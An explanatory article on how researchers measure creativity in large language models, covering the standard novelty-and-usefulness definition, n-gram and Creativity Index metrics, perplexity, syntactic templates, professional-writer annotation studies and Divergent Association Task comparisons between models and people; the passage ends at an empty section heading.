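# Measuring creativity in large language models: novelty, usefulness and psychometric tests

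## What creativity means and how tests turn it into a number

Psychologists define creativity as the production of things that are both new and useful, and they have tried to measure it in people since the mid-twentieth century. In the 2020s, researchers began giving the same tests, along with some they designed themselves, to large language models. These are programs, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that learn to predict the next word from enormous collections of text and can then write at length. Each test produces a numerical score that depends heavily on how the testers defined creativity, what they asked for and how they marked the answers.

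### The standard definition

Most psychologists work from a definition of creativity with two parts. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger gave it its usual wording in 2012: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Abraham (2023) quotes and disputes this sentence in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*. The idea goes back at least to Morris Stein, who in 1953 described the creative work as a novel one that people accept as "tenable or useful or satisfying". Some authors write novelty or unusualness instead of originality, and usefulness, value, fit or appropriateness instead of effectiveness.

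Novelty and usefulness both depend on something outside the output. Novelty is how far the output differs from a reference set, which may be a body of text, the known solutions to a problem or the answers most people give. Usefulness is how well it serves its purpose or fits its context, and usually someone has to judge this.

Some definitions add surprise as a third condition. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) describes creative ideas as "new, surprising, and valuable". An idea may be surprising because it was improbable, because it fits a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed, or because it had seemed impossible. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton borrows a similar list from the criteria for a patent, which require an invention to be new, useful and not obvious.

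Boden also asks to whom an idea must be new. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden calls the girl's idea psychologically creative because she did not copy it, but not historically creative because Shakespeare wrote it first. This distinction determines which texts an evaluator should compare a sentence with. To check whether the sentence is new to the world, the evaluator searches as much existing writing as possible, but checking whether it is new to a language model requires the model's training text, which developers often keep private.

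The usual reason for not scoring novelty alone is that something can be new and worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of a meaningless string of letters and cites Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". Frank Barron, one of the first psychologists in the field, warned in 1955 that rare answers born of ignorance, randomness or delusion could pass for original ones. Boden argues that a computer can combine ideas forever, like marbles shaken in a bag, but a combination has a point only if some intelligible link joins its parts.

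In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave a range of models the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible and scores the list by how far apart the words are in meaning. For comparison, a program picked ten nouns at random from WordNet, a dictionary database, 500 times. Under the main scoring method, no family of models beat the random draws at any setting they tried, even though the program had no ideas, creative or otherwise.

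Not everyone accepts that a creative idea must be useful. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it kills its victims before they can suffer much, and so is no good to anyone, including its maker. The psychologist Robert Weisberg objects that judgments of value change over time, so any judgment of creativity based on them will change too. Without usefulness, they need another way to rule out random novelty. Hills and Bird require that the thing was produced in the right way, and Weisberg requires that its maker intended the novelty. An evaluator who has only a model's text can check neither condition, so usefulness is their most practical way to distinguish unusual ideas from random ones.

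### Person, process and product

People call a person, a process or a product "creative". Most definitions start with the product and treat persons and processes as creative to the extent that they yield creative products. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists the environment, called "press", which completes the four Ps that psychologists often cite.

Whether a language model counts as creative can depend on which of these we consider. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* that model outputs can arguably be as creative as human ones if only the product counts, but that the opposite conclusion follows if the process, the creator and its surroundings count. Tests don't resolve this dispute because they collect only text. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, but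 that reasoning is also text and may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

Abraham thinks psychologists have been careless even with human subjects, because they have judges rate a participant's answers and then draw conclusions about the mental operations behind them. Stein had already given a counterexample in 1953. A child who fixes the bell on a tricycle for the first time may go through stages much like those of a genius at work, though the product is only a working bell. Conversely, a language model's output could satisfy both halves of the standard definition even if nothing resembling human thought produced it.

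The idea of a creative "person" is hard to apply to a language model. Psychologists treat creativity as a trait when someone's answers are good across many questions compared with other people's. A language model gives different answers under a different instruction or sampling setting, so its score describes the combination of model, instruction and settings. A model may also give a very unusual answer but repeat it every time. Its answers are then individually high in novelty but low in diversity, which is the degree to which a model's outputs differ across repeated samples.

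### Divergent and convergent thinking

Accounts of modern creativity research usually start with J. P. Guilford's 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, which described creative people as able to generate many, varied and original ideas. Guilford later mapped human intellect as a grid of separate abilities, and two operations in it, divergent and convergent production, became the field's basic terms. *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966* (Guilford and Hoepfner, 1966) defines divergent production as generating information from given information, with the emphasis on "variety and quantity of output from the same source". Convergent production emphasizes reaching a unique or conventionally accepted best answer, which the given information probably determines in full. Listing things to do with a brick calls for divergent thinking, while solving an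 anagram calls for convergent thinking.

Two families of tests developed around novelty and usefulness. In the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, people complete open-ended verbal and drawing tasks, and markers score their answers for fluency (how many relevant ideas they contain), flexibility (how many categories the ideas span), originality (how rare the ideas are) and elaboration (how detailed they are). In the remote associates test, people see three words and try to find a fourth that connects them. The test is based on Sarnoff Mednick's 1962 theory that creative thought links distant ideas.

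Divergent tasks have since become the dominant way to assess creative potential, and many papers treat a divergent-thinking score as a creativity score. But Guilford argued in 1967 that creative thinking is not merely a matter of divergent production, as *Problems in the Assessment of Creativity* notes. E. Paul Torrance similarly cautioned in *Scientific Views of Creativity and Factors Affecting its Growth* that a high score on his tests does not guarantee creative behaviour.

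The two kinds of task also assess usefulness differently. The answer key for a convergent question already accounts for usefulness, since a word that fails to connect the three clues is wrong. Open questions have no answer key, so whoever marks them must judge separately whether each answer makes sense.

### The tools behind the scores

Automatic scoring of meaning relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word or a passage, and a program learns these lists from text so that words which appear in similar surroundings get similar numbers. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "cat" is (4, 3), "dog" is (3, 4) and "treaty" is (−3, 4), and picture each as an arrow drawn from the same point. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

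cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the arrows, each 5 here. For "cat" and "dog" this gives (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. For "cat" and "treaty" it gives (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. Semantic distance is one minus the similarity, so "dog" is 0.04 from "cat" and "treaty" is 1.00 from it. Nakajima and colleagues multiply these distances by 100 and average them over all pairs of the first seven valid words in a list.

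N-grams are cruder and ignore meaning. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "the cat sat on the moon" contains five two-word n-grams, from "the cat" to "the moon". If a reference corpus contains all of them except "the moon", one in five is new, and the sentence has an n-gram novelty of 20 per cent. The same words in reverse order, "moon the on sat cat the", make no sense but score close to 100 per cent, because hardly anyone has written those word pairs.

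Sampling temperature controls how often a model's output includes less likely words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, rescales the results so that they sum to one, and then draws a word at random using the new probabilities. Suppose that after "she poured the" a model gives "tea" 80 per cent and "gravel" 20 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, "tea" rises to about 94 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 67 per cent. When Nakajima and colleagues compared settings of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, novelty scores rose with temperature for some model families and fell for others.

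Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1. Creativity studies often use Spearman's version, which compares only the rank order. If a human judge ranks four stories 1, 2, 3, 4 and an automatic metric ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the Spearman correlation is 0.8. Nakajima and colleagues scored word lists with two embedding systems, GloVe and SBERT, and found a correlation of 0.73. That is strong agreement, but some lists could still change rank when the evaluator switches embeddings. Tutone and colleagues treat anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as very weak or negligible.

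### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives much the same result on a second occasion or with a second marker. It is valid to the degree that it measures what it claims to measure, which researchers often check by correlating its scores with an outside measure, such as another test or a record of creative achievement. Reliability is easier to achieve than validity. For example, counting the letters in a person's surname gives the same result every time, but the count is not a valid measure of creativity. Reliability can be even easier to achieve with a language model. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so the model gives nearly the same answers at a second sitting, however good or bad the test is.

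A creativity test that is valid for people is not automatically valid for language models. Psychologists trust the Divergent Association Task partly because people who do well on it also tend to do well on older divergent-thinking tests. People taking the task must search their memories for ten unrelated nouns, and skill at this kind of search may explain the correlation. A program that draws nouns from a dictionary can score high without any such search, so its score is no evidence of the skill. Researchers have to test language models to find out whether a high score is evidence of the skill in them.

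Creativity tests validated on people also need fresh checks for models because models may already know the tests. Nakajima and colleagues asked models to maximise their score on the Divergent Association Task, naming the test but not explaining how it was scored. Most model families then produced more distant words than they had under the ordinary instructions, which suggests that they had absorbed descriptions of the test from their training text. Few human volunteers know the test this well. Validation is also statistically harder for models, because a study on people can recruit hundreds of separate individuals, whereas fewer models are available and many of them learned from overlapping text. Tutone and colleagues call the link between divergent-thinking tests and creativity unproven for people as well as for AI.

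### From construct to number

Psychologists call the thing they want to measure a construct. Getting from a construct to a published score takes a task, which elicits answers, and a scoring rule, which converts the answers into a number. In the brick example, the construct is the ability to produce ideas that are new and useful, and the task is to name uses for a brick. Suppose the answers are "a doorstop", "grind it up to colour paint" and "envelope Tuesday cloud". If the scoring rule is semantic distance from the word "brick", the nonsensical third answer may well score highest, and an average over all the answers will count it towards creativity.

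The scoring rule here ignored usefulness, although the task left room for it. Other tasks leave no room for usefulness at all. The Divergent Association Task requires ten unrelated nouns, which serve no purpose, so nobody can judge how useful they are. The test excludes misspellings, proper names and words that are not nouns, but these rules check only form, and nouns drawn at random from a dictionary pass easily.

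A creativity score can also fail to reflect usefulness even when evaluators have rated it. In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco observe that the two-part definition is widely accepted but has been difficult to turn into a scoring rule. A plain average, for instance, allows great novelty to make up for a complete lack of usefulness.

Novelty is easier to score automatically than usefulness. With a reference corpus or a set of embeddings, a computer can score the novelty of thousands of outputs. Usefulness requires a stated purpose and some way of telling whether the output meets it. Boden observed that aesthetic values are hard to recognise, harder to put into words and harder still to state clearly enough for a program to apply. She made an exception for more regulated domains, and mentioned an early program for locating leaks in oil pipelines, where the criteria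 of success were clear enough for the computer to apply. A computer can also check whether code runs, but it has no comparably clear criteria for judging a short story.

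## Novelty measured against existing text

Many evaluations of language models score only novelty, which is easier to automate than usefulness. Tutone and colleagues note that human ratings are hard to collect and replicate. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, proposed an automatic metric because human graders cannot keep up with the volume of text that models produce. Novelty scores also allow comparison with earlier results, which is why *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) uses them while acknowledging that they are only proxies for creativity.

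### Novel compared to what?

Every novelty score depends on a reference set, even if the evaluator doesn't name it. *GENIE* (2026) lists four kinds in current use: the model's training text, the outputs of other models, human answers, and the model's own other outputs. The choice of set can reverse a result, because a story may share no long phrase with anything on the web and still be nearly identical to the stories ten other models write from the same prompt.

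The date of the reference set also matters. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) scores a text by the share of its 4-grams that are absent from the Pile, a public text collection from 2020. Naming the corpus is good practice, but any catchphrase coined after 2020 will count as new, even if it is now a cliché.

Evaluators also need human writing for comparison, because even original human prose shares short phrases with a corpus of billions of words. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) first compared the output of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, with documents that the Pile's makers had held back from training. But a quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the training text, apparently because the Pile contains duplicates. Against this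 contaminated baseline, Pythia looked more novel than human writers at every phrase length.

Merrill and colleagues then switched the human baseline to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cut-off date. This time, 93 per cent of the largest Pythia model's 10-token runs were new, compared with 98 per cent for people. For two-token runs, the figures were 8 per cent for the model and 5 per cent for people. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) had found the opposite pattern in much smaller models, which were less novel than human text in short runs and more novel in long ones. Anyone claiming that a model is "less novel than people" therefore needs to state the corpus, the human baseline and the length of the runs.

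### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues call their metric the Creativity Index. It estimates how much of a text someone could assemble from pieces of existing web pages. The evaluator picks a minimum length L, say five words, and finds every run of at least L consecutive words that also occurs in the corpus. All the words inside those runs count as reused, and the rest count as unique. The share of unique words is the text's L-uniqueness:

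U(L) = unique words / all words

Longer runs are less likely to have a match, so U(L) rises or stays level as L grows. The index adds up eight values:

Creativity Index = U(5) + U(6) + … + U(12)

Nearly all runs shorter than this range occur somewhere on the web, and hardly any longer ones do. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) averages the values instead of adding them, so the score falls between 0 and 1. For a fixed set of lengths, the two versions rank texts identically.

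Suppose the corpus contains the first seven words of the twelve-word sentence "At the end of the day the lighthouse ate its keeper whole" as a continuous run, but no run of five or more words that extends past the seventh. At L = 5, 6 and 7, those seven words count as reused and five remain, so U is 5/12, or about 0.42. At the five lengths from L = 8 to L = 12, nothing matches, so U is 1. The index is 3 × 5/12 + 5 × 1 = 6.25 out of a possible 8, or 0.78 on average.

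Changing the opening gives "With daylight hours now fully concluded, the lighthouse ate its keeper whole," which still has twelve words and the same idea but is worse prose. If none of its five-word runs occurs in the corpus, its index is 8, the maximum. *One Model, Many Modes* acknowledges that n-gram scores can reward new wording without new ideas. Lu, Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that the index mainly reflects variety of vocabulary and phrasing.

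Two methods partly solve this problem. Lu, Sclar and colleagues offer a second version of the index that uses word embeddings to count close paraphrases as matches too. *GENIE* does not match words. It uses a language model to write questions about a story's plot, setting and other features, answers them for the story and for a stated population of other stories, and scores how much the answers differ. Paraphrasing a story did not significantly change any of these scores, but changing a feature such as the setting did. Incoherent documents can still score as highly novel, so the evaluators first filter them out with a separate coherence score.

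The search behind the index has to be fast because the corpus contains hundreds of millions of web pages. A naive program would look up every possible run of words, which takes about 44,000 lookups for a 300-word text. DJ Search, the algorithm Lu, Sclar and colleagues wrote, starts with the first five words. If they occur in the corpus, it adds the next word and looks again. If they don't, it drops the first word and continues from there. It never backtracks, so it needs at most about 600 lookups for the same text.

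They used this tool to compare novels, poems and speeches by accomplished writers with text from models of the time, including GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA 2. The human writers' index was on average 66.2 per cent higher than the models'. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. Training the models on human preferences, a standard step in turning a raw model into an assistant, lowered their index by 30.1 per cent on average. The drop was only 8.9 per cent when paraphrases counted as matches, so much of the loss was in wording.

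*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) contrasts this drop with a later finding that such training raises novelty. The results may conflict partly because the studies define novelty differently. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and Pan (2025) combine quality and unseen n-grams in their novelty score, so a model can score higher by writing better.

Any text already in the reference corpus scores zero on this index, so Hemingway's work would be rated wholly unoriginal. For older human works, Lu, Sclar and colleagues therefore remove every document that copies, quotes or cites the text from the corpus before searching it.

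GPT-4 had learned from newer and partly private text that the corpus lacked, so phrases it had copied could pass for new ones. The researchers instead used a corpus of passages written by three open models, and the index for human writing was 30.3 per cent higher than GPT-4's. But models that learn from similar data tend to write alike, as the researchers expected. A corpus of model prose therefore favours human writers, and the 30.3 per cent gap partly reflects how closely GPT-4 resembles other models.

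Raw scores from different corpora are not comparable. Lu, Liu and colleagues computed L-uniqueness at L = 5 for the same film and story plots against two public corpora. The human-written plots scored 0.65 against one and 0.48 against the other, while the model-written plots scored 0.47 and 0.26. The human-written plots scored higher on both corpora, but their score on the second was almost the same as the model score on the first. The choice of lengths also affects the gap between human and model text.

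### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The evaluator feeds the text to a scoring model, records the probability it gave to each token in light of the preceding ones, and computes:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × [ln P(t₁) + ln P(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln P(t_N | all earlier tokens)] )

Here N is the number of tokens. Suppose the scoring model assigns the tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the formula gives the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty per token was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1.

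Some evaluators treat high perplexity as a sign of surprise or originality. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for scoring short literary texts in Persian, uses rescaled perplexity as a proxy for originality relative to the language at large and multiplies it by a measure of diversity. The implicit reference set is the text the scoring model was trained on, and a model trained on different text would give different probabilities. Tutone and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, so their figures hold only for that model.

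A fresh metaphor raises perplexity, but so do a typing error, an unfamiliar surname and an incoherent sentence. Lu, Liu and colleagues point out that researchers developed perplexity to measure fluency, with lower scores being better. Using high perplexity as a sign of creativity therefore rewards text that the original measure would rate as less fluent.

Creativity Index and perplexity also disagreed on the plots studied by Tutone and colleagues. The average Creativity Index was 0.72 for human plots and 0.53 for model plots, while average perplexity was slightly higher for the model plots, at 7.36 against 7.03. The perplexity gap is too small to separate the two kinds of text, because the standard deviation was about 4 in each group. Tutone and colleagues found that neither metric tracked readers' ratings of stories well.

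### Syntactic templates

A text can use new words in a familiar sentence pattern. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) look for such patterns by replacing each word with a tag for its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. "A humorous insight into the perceived class" has the same pattern, although the two phrases share only the word "a". A syntactic template is a sequence of such tags, four to eight long in their study, that recurs often across a set of texts.

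They derive three measures from these tags:

- The compression ratio is the size of the tag sequence divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. Compression programs save space by storing repeated stretches more briefly, so a high ratio means repetitive syntax.
- The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one common template.
- Templates per token is the average number of templates in a text divided by average text length, which stops long texts from looking repetitive merely because they are long.

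All three compare texts within one collection, so they are closer to measures of diversity than of novelty. Shaib and colleagues then used training data as an outside reference set and searched it for the templates. They found 76 per cent of the templates from model-written text and 35 per cent of those from human-written text. In one film summary by the open model OLMo, the wording did not occur in the training data but 33 of the 35 repeated tag sequences did, a kind of borrowing that an n-gram metric would miss.

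More random sampling changed which words the model chose but did little to remove the templates. When OLMo summarised film reviews, about 96 to 98 per cent of its summaries contained a six-tag template at every setting tried.

Lu, Liu and colleagues found repeated wording that readers may be noticing. Several model-written plots signalled a twist with nearly the same sentence, in which someone's life or journey "takes a turn when" something happens. Human plots that shared an eight-tag pattern filled it with quite different words. However, the measure misses new ideas expressed in ordinary sentences, which limits its use for research papers, where formulaic prose is normal.

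### What professional writers judged creative

All these metrics assume that text is more likely to be creative if it differs from a reference set. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption phrase by phrase. They collected 8,618 annotations of human and model fiction from 26 professional writers, recruited through leading American writing programmes and a freelancing site.

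The human fiction consisted of 50 passages of about 400 words from *The New Yorker*. Two open models, OLMo and the larger OLMo-2, each wrote 25 passages from one-sentence summaries of the originals, with an instruction to imitate the author's style. Saakyan and colleagues chose these models because their training text is public, which allows an accurate count of what is new to them. They split each passage into short expressions and highlighted about half, favouring those with unusual word sequences. Three writers read each passage closely and answered three questions about every highlighted expression:

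- Does it make sense on its own?
- Does it make sense in this passage?
- Is it novel, in the sense of unusual, surprising or otherwise original?

An expression counted as creative for a writer who answered yes to all three questions, so the definition covers both parts of the standard definition of creativity. The writers could also mark creative expressions that nobody had highlighted, and they added 241.

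Saakyan and colleagues measured n-gram novelty using a perplexity computed from raw counts instead of a neural network. They estimated each word's probability by finding the longest run of words immediately before it that also occurs in the training corpus, then calculating how often the word came next there. They then fitted a regression that accounted for differences between writers, passages and sources of text.

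Each increase of one standard deviation in novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative (an odds ratio of about 1.96), but the chance remained low. For a typical writer reading human text, the fitted regression implies a chance of about 3.6 per cent for an expression of average novelty and about 6.8 per cent for one a standard deviation higher. Even among the most novel quarter of expressions, the writers judged only about 9 per cent creative, so an evaluator who uses novelty to pick out creative phrases will be wrong most of the time.

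Many good phrases also scored low on the metric. A quarter of the distinct creative expressions had below-average novelty, and 8 per cent were in the lowest quarter. One writer praised "Even when you're here, you're not here" for conveying a narrator's emotional distance from his partner. Its words are among the most ordinary in the data, and its effect depends on the rest of the passage, which an n-gram count leaves out.

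Saakyan and colleagues report average agreement among the writers of 0.78 on novelty and 0.72 on contextual fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level of coin-flipping. The novelty figure needs careful interpretation because the writers called only about 7 per cent of expressions novel. Two people who each picked 7 per cent at random would agree on about 87 per cent of expressions, mostly by leaving the same ones unmarked, and would score 0.74 on this scale. So the writers may often have chosen different phrases, and differences in taste could explain some of the 91 per cent, but not all of it, because 79 per cent of the distinct high-novelty expressions were not judged creative by any writer.

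### Why novelty cost the models contextual fit

Saakyan and colleagues next tested whether novel expressions fit their passages less well, excluding any that made no sense on their own. In human text, novelty had no detectable effect. Each standard deviation of novelty cut the odds of a good fit by about 16 per cent in OLMo's text and about 38 per cent in OLMo-2's, though only OLMo-2's slope differed clearly from the human one. At average novelty, OLMo-2's phrases fit slightly better than the human writers' did, so its problem was with more novel phrases. A writer criticised one of these, "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust", for mixing its metaphors.

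The study did not test the cause, but two explanations are plausible. First, a novelist usually chooses an unusual phrase to suit the scene, while the open models drew each word at random from their predicted probabilities. Some of the models' rare phrases may have been accidents of sampling, and others may have been literary decoration prompted by the instruction to imitate an author. Second, *New Yorker* fiction is revised and edited, so an author or editor may have cut the novel phrases that failed, while the models' passages had no comparable revision.

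Padmakumar and colleagues found a related trade-off in stories, poems and creative uses of tools. Methods that change how a trained model generates text raised the share of unseen n-grams but lowered quality. Using a larger model, or one with further training, improved the balance between novelty and quality.

In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, two leading models of 2025, each wrote five passages, which four of the writers annotated. For both models, the odds that an expression was creative were about half the human odds, with wide margins of error (roughly 0.28 to 0.94 times). Novelty again seemed to go with poorer fit, but the effect was far from statistically significant (p = 0.32 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for Claude). The novelty scores were less exact because the developers keep these models' training text private. The follow-up is reasonable evidence that both models wrote fewer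 creative phrases than the published authors, but weak evidence about how novelty affects fit.

### Models as close readers

A language model that reads the whole passage might judge novelty better than n-gram counts, which may miss context. Saakyan and colleagues asked models, as they had asked the writers, to find the novel expressions in a passage and, separately, those that did not fit. They scored the answers by F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model scores high only if it finds most of the expressions the writers marked and adds few others.

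The best models scored above 40 at identifying novel expressions, while random selection scored 9.6. At identifying expressions that did not fit their passage, they scored below 20, compared with 2.3 for random selection. Smaller models did worse even after training on the writers' annotations. A perfect score was unrealistic because it would require reproducing every writer's personal judgments. Still, the models were better at spotting unusual phrases than at noticing when a phrase was wrong for its passage. N-gram metrics also neglect this second half of creativity.

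They then compared this kind of judge with the Creativity Index on an existing dataset, in which three expert writers had chosen between imitations of famous authors written by trained human writers and by language models. When a passage led its rival by one standard deviation in GPT-5's count of novel expressions, the odds that the experts preferred it were multiplied by 1.88, compared with 1.66 for the same lead in the Creativity Index. GPT-5's count of ill-fitting expressions did not predict the experts' choices, but it helped predict the choices of ordinary users in a separate set of comparisons between models.

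The difference between 1.88 and 1.66 is small. Adding the index to a regression that already contained GPT-5's novelty scores did not improve it, and adding GPT-5's scores to one that already contained the index helped only marginally (p = 0.096). Each choice was also between a human-written and a machine-written text, so a metric could do well partly by recognising machine prose if the experts tended to prefer the human version.

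### What the metrics do well

N-gram metrics detect reuse better than they detect creativity. Merrill and colleagues found the largest Pythia model reproducing 64 tokens of a standard software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. A human rater who did not know the licence could not have spotted the copy. The same method showed that larger Pythia models reused more of their training text, and that lowering the sampling temperature also increased reuse. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71 per cent of 10-grams were new, compared with 93 per cent under ordinary sampling. Developers who worry about copyright or memorisation need figures like these.

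A match does not prove that the model copied a particular document, since the same phrase may appear in many places. Still, a long match is stronger evidence about a passage's novelty than the absence of one. Merrill and colleagues reason that a passage that repeats its source word for word almost certainly repeats the meaning too, so the novelty of its wording may set an upper limit on the novelty of its content. New wording does not guarantee new content, because nonsense usually has new wording too.

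Stock phrasing also helps to identify machine text. Lu, Sclar and colleagues treated a low Creativity Index as a sign that a model had written a passage. Their method outperformed DetectGPT, then the strongest detector that needed no training examples. Editors can use templates to find sentence patterns that a model overuses, such as repeated statements that a plot takes a turn.

The scores are quick to compute and repeatable. An exact search for a phrase takes milliseconds, and the same text, corpus and settings should always produce the same number, whereas a panel of readers might not give the same ratings twice. Repeatability also depends on a stable search service. Saakyan and colleagues had to discard 37 expressions because their online search tool had returned different values for them on different occasions.

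## Tests that ask for unrelated words

N-gram metrics and perplexity can score any text, but the scores are hard to compare when models have written about different things. The Divergent Association Task (DAT) avoids this problem because everyone is given the same task, to name ten unrelated nouns. Psychologists published it as a test for people in 2021, and researchers have since given it to dozens of language models.

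### How the task works

*Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) describes a divergent-thinking test designed so that a computer could mark it. The test draws on two kinds of theory about creativity. In associative theories, creative people's memories link remote ideas more easily, while in executive theories, creative people are better at suppressing obvious associations. Either ability should help someone who has just written "cat" to avoid writing "dog" next.

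Participants have four minutes. They may write only single-word nouns, and must avoid names, technical terms and objects they can see. Olson and colleagues ruled out names and technical terms because very specific words can inflate a score. Naming objects in the room tends to lower the score, because nearby objects are often related. The scoring program keeps the first seven valid words, so a participant can misspell three and still get a score.

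The score is the average semantic distance over all pairs of words, multiplied by 100:

DAT = 100 × (sum of [1 − cos(a, b)] over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Seven words make 21 pairs, but three words are enough to show the method. One participant's list included "bag", "bee" and "burger". The distance is 0.77 between "bag" and "bee", 0.74 between "bag" and "burger", and 0.76 between "bee" and "burger", so the score for these three words alone would be 100 × (0.77 + 0.74 + 0.76) / 3 = 75.7. The participant also wrote "feast", which is 0.85 from "bag" and 0.77 from "bee" but only 0.61 from "burger". Adding it lowers the score to 75.0.

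The full list scored 78, close to the human average. A list of body parts scored 50, while "hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" scored 95. People almost never score above 100. Olson and colleagues give the theoretical maximum as 200, but that would require every word's arrow to point directly away from every other, which is impossible with more than two arrows. If each of the seven arrows has length 1, the squared length of their sum is 7 plus twice the total of the 21 cosines. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/6 and the score is at most 116.7.

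### What the human studies found

Olson and colleagues compared DAT scores with two older tests. One asks for many uses of a common object, and the other asks for a word that links two others, such as "neck" for "giraffe" and "scarf". Among 285 Australian undergraduates, DAT scores correlated 0.32 with the originality of the uses, 0.35 with their flexibility and 0.23 with the quality of the linking words. The correlations were similar in an earlier group of 141 students. Among the 57 students in that group who seemed to have followed the instructions without any special strategy, the correlations with originality and flexibility rose to about 0.5.

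Scores were also fairly stable, correlating at 0.73 when 50 people took the test twice, two weeks apart. In an online sample of 8,572 people from 98 countries, age, gender, country and multilingualism together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in scores.

These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.32 means the two tests share about 10 per cent of their variance. In part of the online sample, where people gave only one use for each of two objects, the correlation with originality fell to 0.13, which Olson and colleagues attribute to the shortened test. They defend the modest correlations by arguing that the older tests agree with each other no better. Among the 285 undergraduates, the correlation between originality of uses and quality of linking words was only 0.09.

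These comparisons were all with other short tests, and Olson and colleagues left comparisons with real creative achievement to future research. They acknowledged that naming unrelated words measures originality more clearly than appropriateness, and that a high score might partly reflect loosely organised thinking. Olson described the task as measuring "only a sliver of one type of creativity" in Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021).

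### Models against people

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) gave the task to five models and compared their scores with those of the same online sample. GPT-4, set to choose the most likely word at each step, scored 89.1, higher than 96.1 per cent of people. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 80.8, slightly above the human average, and three smaller models did worse. When Chen and Ding simply asked for ten nouns, the models named words that were more closely related, so they had been responding to the instruction to choose unrelated words.

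Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, used a much larger human sample, 100,000 people from English-speaking countries, and collected 500 lists from each model. GPT-4 again beat the human average, GeminiPro roughly matched it, and GPT-4-turbo scored lower than the older GPT-4. They then added models released up to June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, found that models usually outscore the average person but not the best people on divergent-thinking tasks in general.

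The average of the top half of people is a less demanding standard than it sounds. If scores follow a bell curve, it falls at about the 79th percentile. This average is also somewhat inflated, because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose these people by their scores on a single attempt. With a retest correlation of 0.73, they would probably score closer to the general average on a second attempt. Each model's figure, by contrast, is already an average of 500 attempts.

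A model's percentile also depends on which people it is compared with, so a claim that it beats a given share of people needs to describe them. At its highest temperature, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, which beat 72 per cent of the 100,000 people. The same score would have beaten about 87 per cent of Olson and colleagues' first student group, which averaged 78.4 with a standard deviation of 6.35. Volunteers in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, an early comparison with GPT-4, averaged 76.95.

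More recent models still tend to score above the human average. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) report average scores of 81.1 for models and 78.4 for people. GPT-5.4 scored highest among the 55 models they tested, although it put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. Its human benchmark was 80.86, though it scored all ten words instead of seven. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. After allowing for differences between model families, Zhuo and colleagues found that scores rose by about 1.5 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

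A curve fitted the data better than a straight line, which the researchers describe as diminishing returns. But if they counted parameters in billions, the only unit that gives plausible scores, their coefficients imply that scores peak at about 100 billion parameters and then decline. The exact peak means little, because a quadratic curve has to turn somewhere and the researchers had to estimate the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Still, the results give no reason to expect the largest models to score highest.

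### Random nouns and test-aware models

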